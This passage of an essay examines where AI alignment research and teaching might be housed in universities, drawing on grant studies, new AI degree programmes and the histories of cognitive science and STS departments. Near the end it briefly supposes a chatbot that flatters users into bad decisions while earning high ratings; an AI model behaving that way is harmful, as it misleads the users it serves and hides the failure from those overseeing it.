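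Grant reviewers seem to be wary of such work as well. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016), Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua studied 18,476 proposals made to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Their data included rejected proposals, which is rare. They scored each proposal by how many fields the applicants had assigned it to and how distant those fields were. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded, and this held across main fields and types of institution.

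A later study of 44,419 grants, awarded by the UK's research councils between 2006 and 2018, complicates this result. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* (Ye Sun, Giacomo Livan and colleagues, 2021) found that interdisciplinary investigators had less impact at first than similar specialists but were better at winning funding over the long run. The British study covers only people who got at least one grant, whereas the Australian one includes people who failed to get one. Both findings could be correct if interdisciplinary researchers have trouble getting started but do well once established.

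*Slow convergence* (2024), by Enrico Berkes and colleagues, supports that reading. It covers 154,021 people who earned doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. Those whose early work was the most interdisciplinary tended to stop publishing sooner. Those who became more interdisciplinary over their careers had mostly started as specialists.

These studies are observational, and none concerns alignment. Interdisciplinary proposals might fail because reviewers misunderstand them or because they are weaker on average, and success rates alone can't show which. Biomedical careers also depend more on journals and large laboratories than machine learning careers do. Still, the early disadvantages come at a bad time for tenure-track researchers, who have about six years to build a case for tenure. These disadvantages also make it risky to advise a doctoral student in alignment to publish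 in three fields at once.

### The case for strict criteria

The best defence of disciplinary criteria is that committees can judge only what they understand. A psychologist on a hiring committee can spot a flawed experiment but would have to take a proof about AI off switches on trust. A committee that can't tell good work from bad may be won over by confidence, fashionable vocabulary or a famous co-author, and tenure may commit the university to its choice for thirty years.

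A little arithmetic shows why even a fair committee would favour candidates from its own field. Let *s* be how far a candidate's record appears to stand above the average applicant's, and let *ρ* be how reliably the committee can judge that kind of work, from 0 (pure guesswork) to 1 (perfect judgement). A standard formula for the best estimate of the candidate's true quality, measured from the same average, is

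$$\hat{q} = \rho s$$

Suppose the committee judges work in its own field with a reliability of 0.8 and other work with a reliability of 0.4. An outsider who looks outstanding, at *s* = 2, gets an estimate of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. An insider who looks good, at *s* = 1.2, gets 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and should win the post. The outsider loses even though the committee has no bias against them, because it has good reason to discount its less reliable judgments.

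The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to average several judgments. If three people each judge the outsider's work with a reliability of 0.4 and make independent errors, their average has a reliability of about 0.67, and the outsider's estimate rises to 1.33, well ahead of the insider's. Independence matters because three engineers who all misunderstand moral philosophy in the same way would be barely more reliable than one. A department that wants to hire across fields should therefore bring in a judge from the other field before it considers lowering its standards.

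Strict criteria also let candidates know what they must do and make it harder for a committee to invent a reason to prefer a friend's student. They protect the university if alignment's central questions change again, because a strong machine learning researcher can probably move to new problems more easily than someone known for studying a single concern about language models.

Strict criteria are harder to defend at the start of a career than at tenure. An assistant professorship is partly a trial, so a department that makes an uncertain appointment has several years to learn whether it was right. It loses that chance if it applies strict criteria at the shortlist. It might also defeat the purpose of a post created for alignment by passing over the best alignment researcher for a stronger conventional specialist who has only added the word "alignment" to an application.

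Amato and colleagues propose a compromise. When the norms of a candidate's field differ sharply from the department's, the department would write down how it will evaluate the candidate fairly by that field's standards. For the invented candidate, it might state that the philosophy article and the experiment count as research, and that at least one letter writer must be competent to judge each. This document would be most useful if she had it when she arrived, while she could still decide what to write. But it would not bind the colleagues who vote on her case six years later, some of whom the department may not yet have hired.

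## Degree programmes: how the host department shapes what students learn

Departments also shape future applicants for alignment posts through the degrees they host. The host normally sets the entry requirements, the core courses and the standard for the final project or thesis, and it supplies many of the teachers. These choices depend on one another. If a degree admits students who have never taken calculus and doesn't teach it, neither its machine learning course nor its thesis can require it.

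Many universities are starting AI degrees, but few name safety and even fewer name alignment. The general AI degrees are useful evidence of how a host department shapes a curriculum, especially where one university has created two in different departments.

### Two AI degrees at Maryland

The University of Maryland (2026) has announced two undergraduate degrees in AI, though neither is an alignment degree. The philosophy department, in the College of Arts and Humanities, runs the Bachelor of Arts (BA) in human-centered AI, which began in autumn 2026. The Bachelor of Science (BS) in AI will begin in the computer science department in autumn 2027. The same campus institute helped develop both, so the host departments probably explain more of the difference between them than they would if the degrees were at two different universities.

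The table compares the BA requirements in the University of Maryland's catalogue entry, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Major*, with the BS requirements in the proposal the university sent to the state in March (University of Maryland, 2026).

| | BA, run by philosophy | BS, run by computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | 48–51, plus precalculus | 66–69 |
| Mathematics | Precalculus and a course on formal methods | Calculus I and II, linear algebra, discrete mathematics, and either statistics or a course on preferences and rankings |
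| Programming | Two courses | Two courses, then algorithms and efficient systems for AI |
| AI | One course in AI and one in machine learning | One course in AI and one in data science |
| Ethics and society | AI & Ethics; Designing Fair Systems; Gender, Race and Computing | AI & Ethics; Designing Fair Systems |
| Law and policy | An optional specialisation of seven courses | An optional introduction to AI and law, and some electives |

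The widest gap is in mathematics. Developers train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each of its numbers would affect its errors, then adjusting the numbers to reduce the errors. That calculation uses calculus, which the BA does not require. BA students study some linear algebra and probability, but in courses that also cover logic, sets and graph theory, while BS students spend a whole semester on linear algebra. A BA graduate could run a published test for sycophancy and criticise its assumptions, but would probably need more mathematics to design a new training method.

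Yet only the BA requires every student to take a course called machine learning. The BS requires it only of students who specialise in AI algorithms. The others learn some machine learning in data science and in the course on efficient systems, but they can graduate without a full course in it, even though it is the technique that alignment researchers use most.

Each degree also offers a different half of what a student would need to understand preference training. The BS course on preferences and rankings teaches students to fit mathematical models to judgements about which AI output is better. The BA's optional course on fairness includes social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A student who took only the BS course could fit a score to raters' choices without asking whether a single score treats the raters fairly, while a student who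 took only the BA course might ask that question without knowing how to fit the score.

Computer science borrowed its ethics course from philosophy, while philosophy built its own technical courses. The BA proposal from the University of Maryland (2026) assigns all six of those courses to four people with doctorates in logic, philosophy and computer science. The university justifies the new courses by saying that combined degrees elsewhere keep computer science's long chains of prerequisites, which can shut out students without technical preparation. These courses suit the BA's students better, but the people teaching them may be further from current machine learning research than computer scientists would be.

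Final project requirements differ too. BA students may evaluate, design or criticise an AI system, so a research paper with no code can qualify. They can also replace the capstone seminar with an internship. The BS capstone requires students to design and implement a substantial AI project. A BA student could write a paper arguing that zero is the wrong target for a sycophancy score, while a student making that argument in the BS capstone would also have to build something. The University of Maryland describes the BS as ending with this capstone, but its course lists make it compulsory only in the general specialisation.

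Both degrees mention alignment in their learning outcomes, but in different senses. BA students should be able to ensure "alignment with societal and human values", and BS students should assess AI tools for "alignment with intended goals". Neither degree requires a course on how to achieve either kind of alignment. Their shared ethics course covers opaque algorithms, bias, autonomous weapons, human–robot interaction and artificial moral agents. According to *A Human-Centered Approach to AI* (Weiss, 2026), students debate whether AI can be creative and what would give life meaning if AI replaced work in "AI and the Human Experience", a philosophy course with the same title as the BA's opening course. These questions are worthwhile, but students could answer them well without knowing technical concepts such as reward signals.

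A popular degree can also change its host department. The university expects about 250 full-time students in the BA's first year and 366 by its fifth. For the BS, it expects 500, rising to 732. It has budgeted for the equivalent of three full-time teachers for the BA and five for the BS. It assumes these students will come from other majors on campus and plans to match further support, including faculty posts, to enrolment. Philosophy could therefore gain posts through the BA, as Jacobs's emphasis on enrolment would suggest. But the department would need its new staff to teach programming and machine learning as well as ethics, which may favour logicians over moral philosophers.

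Undergraduate requirements also affect which doctoral programmes a graduate has a realistic chance of entering. A BS graduate applying in philosophy might have taken one philosophy course and have no long essay to submit. A BA graduate applying in computer science would lack calculus and algorithms unless they had chosen to take them. Students can fill these gaps with electives, but only if they know early enough what they will need.

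### Programmes that name safety or alignment

Two British doctoral centres have safety in their names but differ greatly in method. The University of York's *SAINTS CDT* admits about 12 students a year to a PhD in Safe AI and aims for 60 over five years. The first group started in September 2024. Students may come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, health sciences, law, philosophy or sociology. Anyone who can't program attends a free week-long boot camp before the PhD begins. Taught courses take up much of the first six months.

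York's students work mainly in an institute for autonomous systems but also belong to the department of their main discipline. They write an 80,000-word thesis, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. That format probably suits a lawyer or philosopher better than a computer scientist, who needs conference papers to get a job. The research themes include human oversight and explaining a system's behaviour, but also much safety engineering that has little to do with alignment.

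The other centre, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, is led by King's College London with Imperial College London. Its *PhD programme* is built around symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and statements, so researchers can sometimes prove that a system will behave correctly. Students also receive training in ethics and philosophy, but their research is expected to apply symbolic methods. This suits both universities, which are strong in logic and verification. A student who wanted to study the goals that a language model picks up in training would have to find a symbolic approach or apply elsewhere.

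Engineers at the University of Florida are developing a two-year master's degree in AI safety. The university's *Education* page lists three certificates of three courses each, one on technology in its social setting, one on the technical and philosophical foundations of safety, and one on governance. Students finish with a project developed with a company. This is broad for an engineering degree, although the company may have little use for a project that questions whether its product should exist.

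Safety is a smaller part of the University of Chicago's new master's in applied AI. The nine-month programme will start in autumn 2027 in the Physical Sciences Division and the Data Science Institute, according to the university's *UChicago launches new master’s degree in applied AI* (2026). Applicants need a strong technical background. Students will take five electives and four core courses, one of which covers AI security, safety and governance. In every course, they will build a working solution to a practical problem. Graduates should know how to test a product before release, but a single course that also has to cover security and governance leaves little time for alignment.

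Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi, has a new doctorate in human–computer interaction. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI launches first PhD in human-computer interaction* lists human–AI alignment among its subjects, alongside brain–computer interfaces and adaptive systems. The programme is housed in a new human–computer interaction department. Because the field already studies how people use machines, a student there could plausibly work on human raters or judges without having to justify experiments on people.

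Undergraduate degrees tend to use the language of ethics or responsibility. San Diego State University started a degree in AI and human responsibility in 2025. It combines computer science with courses on AI ethics and on technology and the body, according to the Los Angeles Times' *USC and UCLA bet big on AI*. The University of Southern California expects about 50 new students a year in its engineering school's new AI degree, which requires a semester of ethics. Students discuss who is responsible when a self-driving car injures someone and how bias enters policing algorithms. The University at Albany's philosophy department offers a minor in the ethics and philosophy of AI to students from any major (Bump, 2026, *UAlbany Launches Minor in Ethics and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*).

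Other departments host degrees in AI governance. The University of Oxford's *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI* describes a 12-month master's that its politics department shares with its law faculty. Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree* describes a master's in AI, economics and policy that Imperial's business school shares with its computing department. Designers of an alignment degree would probably have to look outside all three candidate departments for a course on regulation.

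Doctoral students can also work on alignment inside an ordinary department if they have a willing supervisor and funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, has funded PhD students in AI existential safety since 2021, but it is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme. Outside funding lets a student choose an unusual subject, though the department still sets the qualifying exams and decides whether the thesis passes.

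### Who teaches ethics to computing students

Maryland's existing computer science major has about 4,000 students and requires no course in ethics or the social side of technology. In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020), Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard analysed 115 syllabi from university technology ethics courses and found that the topics varied a great deal. The goals were more consistent, and teachers commonly wanted students to spot ethical problems and argue about them well. The syllabi came from a list that volunteers had compiled, so they don't represent all courses.

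Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei were more critical in *You Can't Sit With Us* (2021). They reviewed research on computing education and a collection of AI ethics syllabi, and concluded that computer scientists often reduce ethics to problems they can solve with their own tools. On their account, students learn to think they can handle ethics alone and have little reason to consult the humanities or social sciences. For example, students might learn several formulas for fairness without discussing who should choose between them. Syllabi are limited evidence for this because they list readings and topics but not what happens in class. Maryland's BS avoids part of the problem by having a philosopher teach its students.

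*Teaching Ethics in Computing* (2024), a later review by Noelle Brown and colleagues, shows how little is known about what works. It examined 100 papers on ethics teaching from the main computing education venues. Most of the papers did not define "ethics". Sixty-nine evaluated the teaching, usually through students' own reports, course evaluations or the teacher's reflections. Students who say a course made them more thoughtful may be right, but that doesn't show that they would notice a bad assumption in a benchmark two years later.

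Harvard has instead tried placing philosophy inside existing computing courses. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz, the philosopher Alison Simmons and several colleagues described this approach in *Embedded EthiCS* (2019). Philosophers, often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, work with the instructor to find an ethical question in the course's technical material. They then teach a session on it, usually with a short assignment. In a course on learning from rewards, for example, students could discuss whether a user's approval is a good reward for a model that gives financial advice.

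The main advantage of a session in a required computer science course is that it reaches more students than a separate degree. The BA at Maryland will enrol about 250 students, who have chosen a degree with ethics in it. A session in one required course would eventually reach nearly all 4,000 computer science majors, including those who would never choose an ethics course. The philosopher also teaches alongside a computer scientist, who can correct technical mistakes.

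But a session or two can't teach students to build a philosophical argument, which takes repeated writing and criticism. The BA requires three courses on ethics and society, and students who specialise in ethics take six more. Embedded teaching also depends on computing instructors who will give up class time, and on philosophers whose posts may be temporary. Embedded sessions look like the better choice for a university that wants its engineers to recognise when they are making a value judgement, but training people to do conceptual research on alignment requires whole courses.

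### A minimum alignment curriculum

Existing short courses show roughly what an alignment degree would have to cover. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) lists four topics for a five-day course at Oxford: the alignment problem, methods and evaluation, interpretability and monitoring, and the social side of alignment. The course from MAIA, a student group at MIT, includes deception, human oversight, interpretability, liability law and export controls.

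At Stanford, Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment* gives moral philosophy a larger part. In one game, a team receives a moral rule, such as making the worst-off people as well off as possible, and looks for a way to obey it that has terrible results. Another team rewrites the rule to rule out that approach while keeping its original purpose. The exercise resembles both a philosopher's search for counterexamples and a security engineer's attack on a system, so students from either background could start with some useful skill.

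The curriculum sketched below covers these topics and what students need for research on human judgement. "Own" means a typical department of that kind could teach the course with its current staff.

| Course | Computer science | Philosophy | Psychology or cognitive science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus, linear algebra and probability | Borrow | Borrow | Borrow |
| Programming and machine learning | Own | Borrow or build | Borrow or build |
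| Learning from rewards and human preferences | Own | Borrow | Own in part |
| Interpretability and model testing | Own | Borrow | Borrow |
| Moral and political philosophy | Borrow | Own | Borrow |
| Human judgement and experiments on people | Borrow | Borrow | Own |
| Law and governance of AI | Borrow | Borrow | Borrow |
| Alignment seminar and thesis | New | New | New |

Computer science would have to borrow four of the seven established courses, and philosophy six. Psychology or cognitive science falls between them, but cognitive science has no agreed curriculum, so a particular department might have to borrow more or fewer courses than the table suggests. The counts also depend on which courses are on the list. Three of the seven concern building or testing models, and a list with three courses in moral philosophy and one in machine learning would give a different result.

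Prerequisites make it harder for departments to borrow each other's courses. Psychology students can usually take an introductory ethics course without preparation, but philosophy students need some probability and programming before they can take a reinforcement learning course. Even the University of Maryland's BA, which lets students in one specialisation take the computer science department's machine learning course, warns that specialisations may have extra prerequisites. A philosophy department would therefore have to lengthen its degree, admit only students with a technical background, or build its own courses as Maryland did. A computer science department can borrow more easily because most of the humanities courses it needs assume no prior knowledge.

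Experiments on people are the topic a degree is most likely to leave out. Neither of Maryland's degrees requires a course on them in its core, although BA students who specialise in design can study user research. A student on either degree could learn how to train a model on ratings, or what is wrong with treating ratings as values, without learning how to investigate why raters choose as they do. Psychology departments already teach research methods to large classes, so universities could fill this gap cheaply.

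Departments can share courses more easily than a thesis, because choosing examiners is hard for the same reason as choosing letter writers for a tenure case. A student who trained two models to debate and tested them on 200 people would need one examiner who could check the training and another who could check the experiment. The host department could require an examiner from a second department and tell students this when they choose their topic.

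## What happened when cognitive science became a department

Cognitive science is a close precedent for an alignment department because it also began with researchers from several disciplines who shared a question. They started a journal, then a society, then a doctoral programme, and one university eventually created a department. Few other universities did the same, and psychologists came to write most of the field's papers.

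### From a journal to a department

The AI researchers Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 with Allan Collins, a psychologist who also worked in AI. Collins complained in the first issue that existing journals followed old disciplinary lines, so people working on the same problems had no common place to discuss them. Psychology had only recently moved away from behaviourism, which treated talk of processes inside the head as unscientific. The psychologist Dedre Gentner explains in *Psychology in Cognitive Science* (2010) that psychologists who joined the new field felt they had a lot to learn from AI, linguistics and philosophy.

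The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American grant-maker, funded cognitive science and in 1978 received a report on the field from a committee of researchers. The committee named the six disciplines that definitions of the field still list, and gave them the common objective of discovering what the mind can represent and compute and how the brain does it.

In 1979 Collins, Schank and the psychologist Don Norman incorporated the Cognitive Science Society, which held its founding meeting at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). Four of the six main talks dealt largely with how a mind or a program might represent what it knows. One researcher in this tradition wrote out more than 80 statements about how liquids behave, for example that unsupported water on a flat surface will spread out. People rarely state such knowledge, but they use it when they rush to put a cloth in the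 path of a spill.

According to UCSD's *Department History*, researchers from seven disciplines spent the next decade running joint classes, seminars and projects, and the university created an interdisciplinary PhD. In 1986 the university decided to establish the world's first cognitive science department, so the researchers were already teaching and working together before they had a department. The department added its own PhD alongside the interdisciplinary one, which still involves twelve departments, from music to psychiatry.

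By 2019 only four cognitive science departments granted PhDs, according to *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020). Bachelor's degrees spread further, to 33 North American institutions by 2018. But Tania Lombrozo says in *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education* that few universities have a cognitive science department, so most that teach the subject apparently do so without one.

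### The verdict of failure

In *What Happened to Cognitive Science?* (2019), Rafael Núñez and colleagues argued that the field had failed. Núñez himself works in the field's first department, at UCSD.

The argument depends on the difference between a multidisciplinary field, where researchers from several disciplines study a subject in their own ways, and an interdisciplinary field, where they develop a common framework and common methods. Núñez and colleagues thought that cognitive science had started as the first and was supposed to become the second. They looked for signs of this change in four places.

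| Indicator | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' affiliations | 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Most authors worked in psychology |
| Citations | Citations to and from the journal in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Cognitive psychology increasingly dominated |
| Professors' training | The four departments that granted PhDs | Psychologists were overrepresented, and nobody had trained in anthropology |
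| Undergraduate requirements | All 33 North American bachelor's programmes in 2018 | No single course was compulsory everywhere, and no programme clearly required anthropology |

The first two results show too little diversity in the journal, and the last shows too little agreement about what students should learn. Students took many of their required courses in other departments, especially psychology. Núñez and colleagues concluded that the field had failed "to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". They also thought it failed to meet a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that researchers in a successful programme share a core of assumptions and keep making progress with them.

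Later data support the finding about authors. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, collected 9,386 publications from 2012 to 2022 in the journals *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* and the society's conference proceedings. Of the first authors, 57% in the two journals and 50% in the proceedings were from psychology departments. The share in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, was 59%, so a journal founded to escape disciplinary lines now draws on psychology departments about as heavily as a psychology journal does. In 2024, 12 of the 16 members of the society's executive board worked in psychology departments.

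The subjects overlap as well. Eight of the ten most common keywords in the two cognitive science journals were also among the top ten in two leading psychology journals. The exceptions were computational modelling and language acquisition. Abburu and Mukherjee counted any department with "cognitive" in its name as multidisciplinary, so they probably did not overstate psychology's share.

### How psychology came to dominate

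Psychology came to dominate cognitive science over time. Two of the four founders of cognitive science's journal and society came from AI, and the other two were psychologists who leaned towards it. Gentner counted authors in the journal's first two issues of 1978, 1988, 1998 and 2008, and found that psychologists' share rose from about a quarter to more than half. Two issues per decade is a small sample, but larger studies found the same trend.

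Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, used the fields that authors listed when they submitted papers to the journal. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, reports his figures:

| Field listed | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

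Psychology's share fell a little, while the share from AI and computer science fell by more than half. The shares from philosophy and anthropology, already low, also fell. Linguistics grew, but much of that growth was in psycholinguistics, which could also count as psychology.

Authors could list several fields, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The total fell from 124.6% to 107.5%, which weakly suggests that fewer submissions combined these fields. More papers from outside all three could also have lowered the total.

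Psychology's dominance probably had several causes, the first being the number of psychologists. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, notes that the American Psychological Association has more than 118,000 members, while the American Anthropological Association has about 10,000. Cognition is also a much larger specialism within psychology than within anthropology. Even if every discipline had been equally welcome, psychologists would have submitted far more papers.

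Reviewers then imposed psychology's standard of evidence on other fields. In 2010, Gentner complained that some psychologists thought a theory was not worth publishing until someone had tested its predictions on human subjects. In 2019, she was still asking reviewers for the journal and conference to accept a good computer simulation or analysis of a large body of text without requiring a new experiment. A computer scientist with a working model of how people draw analogies might therefore have to recruit participants or find a psychologist who could.

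Gentner also warns of a "rich get richer" effect, because people recognise excellent work more easily in their own field than in others. Once psychologists are the majority of authors, they are likely to be the majority of reviewers and committee members too.

A simple model shows how this can happen without anyone singling out another field. Let *p* be psychologists' share of both authors and reviewers, and treat everyone else as one group. Each reviewer accepts a fraction *a* of papers from their own group and a smaller fraction *b* from the other. If *p′* is psychologists' share of the published papers, then

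$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{pa+(1-p)b}{(1-p)a+pb}$$

Suppose psychologists submit 60% of a journal's papers and make up 60% of its reviewers, and reviewers accept 30% of papers from their own group and 20% from the other. The journal then accepts 26% of psychologists' papers and 24% of the rest, so psychologists write about 62% of what it publishes. If each new round of authors and reviewers has the same mix as the last round's published papers, psychologists reach about 73% after five rounds. Both groups favour their own work equally, but the majority gains because it supplies more of the reviewers, whereas an even split would stay even.

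The real figures did not keep climbing as they do in the model. In 2010, Gentner predicted, partly as a joke, that psychology would take over cognitive science completely by 2038 if the trend continued. Cooper's data suggest that the trend had already levelled off. The model leaves out editors' efforts to balance a journal and changes within the disciplines.

It also leaves out researchers' other options. Cooper's data cover submissions, so rejections cannot account for the fall in AI papers, although the reviewers' reputation may have discouraged some people from submitting. Gentner notes that many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that do not require them to think about cognition. AI researchers also developed their own conferences, and those who could publish there had little reason to face reviewers who wanted an experiment on people.

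Psychologists also became more willing to propose theories of internal mental structures and to build complex computational models, partly because of cognitive science. By 2010, some research that would once have seemed distinctive of cognitive science was ordinary psychology. Some of psychology's apparent dominance may therefore reflect the success of cognitive science's ideas.

Gentner thinks the largest intellectual loss was work on how to represent knowledge, the main subject of the society's first meeting. Psychologists did little of it, she says, because their field rewarded a steady flow of experiments. But research on meaning also declined in computational linguistics as statistical methods spread, so psychology's dominance can't fully explain the loss in cognitive science, though it may have sped it up.

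### What the critics got wrong

A special issue of the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, published eleven commentaries on the verdict that the field had failed. Hardly any of the commentators dispute that psychology is overrepresented. They mostly object to the standard by which Núñez and colleagues judged the field.

Gentner argues that nobody should have expected cognitive science to develop a single theory. She asked Norman and Collins whether the founders had intended the field to have a cohesive subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be one coherent view of cognition. He added that physics and biology don't have a single coherent view of their subjects either, and that no single theory could cover everything from neurons to metaphor. Collins said he hadn't thought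 about it, and that he and his colleagues had just wanted a journal that would bring together AI, psychology and computational linguistics.

These answers are useful, but they came about forty years later, from people defending something they had built. In his 1977 editorial, Collins himself wrote of a "synthesis" of AI, psychology and linguistics, which sounds more ambitious than a meeting place. But the Sloan committee's common objective did not require a common theory. The founders probably disagreed about how much unity they wanted, or had not decided, which weakens the charge that the field broke its original promise.

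Gentner compares cognitive science to a group of people who speak different languages and gather to solve a common problem. They will probably not invent a shared language, but each can learn one or two of the others. She worries about psychology's dominance because it reduces the number of languages in the field. She cares much less about whether researchers ever agree on a theory.

Bender objects to where Núñez and colleagues looked. She examined *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which publishes collections of papers on chosen topics. Of its 42 topics between 2009 and 2018, 13 included anthropological ideas, methods or authors. She classified 55 of the 442 papers in those collections (12%) as dealing with anthropology or culture or using anthropological methods.

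She also shows why classifying citations by journal can understate anthropology's influence. One article in *Cognitive Science*, on how people in rural Madagascar understand death, cited 51 sources, more than half of them anthropological. Only two had appeared in anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish in books or in other fields' journals.

Bender's evidence is weaker as a description of the whole field. The editors of *Topics in Cognitive Science* invite work from outside the mainstream, and the topic with the most papers, to which Bender contributed, was anthropology's place in cognitive science. Her counts show that editors can bring a neglected discipline back into a journal, but not that it would return without their help. She admits that the data on professors' training and course requirements are discouraging.

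Schunn (2019) makes the statistical objection in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* Núñez and colleagues grouped journals with hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins the two journals with the most similar citations, then keeps joining the most similar groups until all form a single tree. A journal with strong links to both psychology and linguistics has to join one branch first. Schunn argues that a tree is therefore the wrong shape for a field meant to connect several disciplines, and that a map or network would describe it better.

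Schunn also interprets the trees differently. Between 2000 and 2014, the core cognitive science journals formed a tighter group and moved further from traditional cognitive psychology journals, which is roughly what one would expect of a field acquiring its own identity. But his criticism applies to only one of the four indicators, and he accepts that psychology has the most influence.

Schunn's reply to the complaint about uneven departments is more useful for a university. In the study, the department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute leaned towards psychology, the one at Johns Hopkins towards linguistics and the one at Central European University towards neuroscience. Núñez and colleagues took this variety as a sign that the field had no core, but Schunn thinks it was a sensible response to limited resources. A small department can't be excellent in six disciplines, so it does better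 to become strong in a few and use those strengths to compete for students. And if every department relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would damage all of them at once.

But variety across departments doesn't help a student whose own department has no anthropologist, and it makes it harder for employers to know what a cognitive science degree means. Schunn replies that cognitive psychology might fail the same test, since psychologists still disagree about something as basic as why people forget.

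Other replies were more optimistic. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, say the field is thriving in research and education. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, argues that it has a coherent subject: what minds are, where they come from and how they work. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts that the original project declined but maintains that the field is alive and well on a different path. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, agree that the field has converged with cognitive psychology in many ways, while keeping a distinctive interdisciplinary character.

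The critics rebut the broadest claim, because a field can be useful without a unified theory or a standard curriculum. They do much less to answer the narrower complaint that one parent discipline had crowded out the others.

### Teaching without a department

In the society's 2025 discussion of higher education, Matt Goldrick argued in *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field* that students trained in a single discipline make the field less interdisciplinary. He called this a fact of life for programmes without a department. His example was a programme with the equivalent of half a professor of its own. Students took 14 courses for the major, but only two of the required courses were specifically for cognitive science students, who could choose about two more.

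Such students might learn psychology from psychologists and logic from philosophers without anyone showing them how the two fit together. Goldrick proposes using the programme's few courses to make those connections. An introductory course could examine the human sense of smell through language, culture and biology, or study morality through philosophy, psychology, anthropology, neuroscience and AI. In one advanced course at Northwestern University, students must connect visiting speakers' talks to the readings and to their other courses. These changes require few resources, but Goldrick's slides include no evidence that they produce better researchers.

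A department would give a programme more control, but Lombrozo notes that even universities with a cognitive science department often rely on other departments for much of the curriculum. She also sees value in letting students take different routes through such a broad field, which is close to Schunn's view of departments.

### Which parent would dominate alignment?

By the same reasoning, computer scientists would probably dominate a department or journal of alignment. They are the largest group in technical AI research, and Markus and colleagues found that they already write most of its material on social questions. Reviewers at an alignment journal would demand results on a model, much as reviewers at *Cognitive Science* demanded experiments on people. They could then respond to a philosopher's analysis of "helpful" the way *Cognitive Science* reviewers responded to a simulation without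 human participants.

A field's founding disciplines are a poor guide to who will still be in it decades later. Half the founders of cognitive science came from AI, but AI accounted for only 11.6% of submissions by the late 2010s, when its researchers had better options elsewhere. Computer scientists might leave academic alignment for the same reason if companies keep hiring them or another problem becomes more exciting. The field would then lean towards whoever stayed, plausibly psychologists, because there are so many of them and people's judgement of AI systems would still need study.

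Cognitive science was also unusually easy for psychology to absorb, because both fields study the mind. Abburu and Mukherjee regard a merger as largely inevitable and see little need to apologise for it, since scientists would still study the mind. Alignment overlaps only partly with computer science. Making a model reliably do what its developers intend is close to ordinary machine learning, so that work could survive being absorbed by computer science quite well. Research on what a model should aim for, or on whether people can judge its answers, would be in more danger because computer scientists have less professional reason to do it.

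The analogy is also weaker because alignment researchers are trying to solve a practical problem. They don't need a unified theory if their methods work, so much of the argument between Núñez and his critics would not apply to them. They can learn from failures that a discipline is missing, whereas no product got worse when anthropologists stopped coming to cognitive science meetings. For example, a company whose chatbot flatters users into bad decisions has a reason to consult someone who studies how people rate answers.

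That protection works only when people notice the failure, and they can miss flattery when an AI system gets high ratings. Without a psychologist to point this out, a department might go on trusting the ratings. Failures that appear only in much more capable systems would come with even less warning.

The history of cognitive science doesn't show that creating departments caused psychology to dominate the field. Núñez and colleagues counted only four cognitive science departments with their own PhD programs, so most of the field's authors must have worked elsewhere. Abburu and Mukherjee suggest that psychologists may write so many of the papers because there are far more psychology departments. If so, the shortage of cognitive science departments may have made the imbalance worse.

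Four departments are too few to settle the question, but the one at Johns Hopkins shows that a department can lean towards linguistics while the field as a whole leans towards psychology. A university that creates an alignment department can likewise choose its own balance. Reserving some posts for philosophers and psychologists from the start would be safer than hoping that a computer science majority will keep voting to hire them.

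## What happened when science and technology studies became a department

Science and technology studies (STS) uses the methods of history, sociology and anthropology to study how people make science and technology. Like cognitive science, it drew on several disciplines, and some universities gave it a department. STS scholars had to decide whether to work alongside scientists and engineers or study them from a distance. Alignment researchers face a similar decision if they want both to criticise AI companies and to influence what those companies build.

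Sheila Jasanoff, who trained in linguistics and law and helped build STS at Cornell and Harvard, points out in *The Floating Ampersand* (2016) that the abbreviation has two meanings. "Science, technology and society" examines how science and technology affect politics, law and the rest of life. "Science and technology studies" tries to explain science and technology themselves, for instance by observing how researchers in a laboratory settle on a fact. Jasanoff thinks the field needs both.

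### Four ways to house STS

The table compares units at four universities. The details for Edinburgh and MIT come from the universities' own accounts, and most of those for Cornell and Harvard come from Jasanoff.

| | Edinburgh | MIT | Cornell | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1966 | 1976 | 1969, department from 1991 | 2002 |
| Host | Science faculty, later social and political science | Humanities, arts and social sciences | Provost's office, later arts and sciences | School of government |
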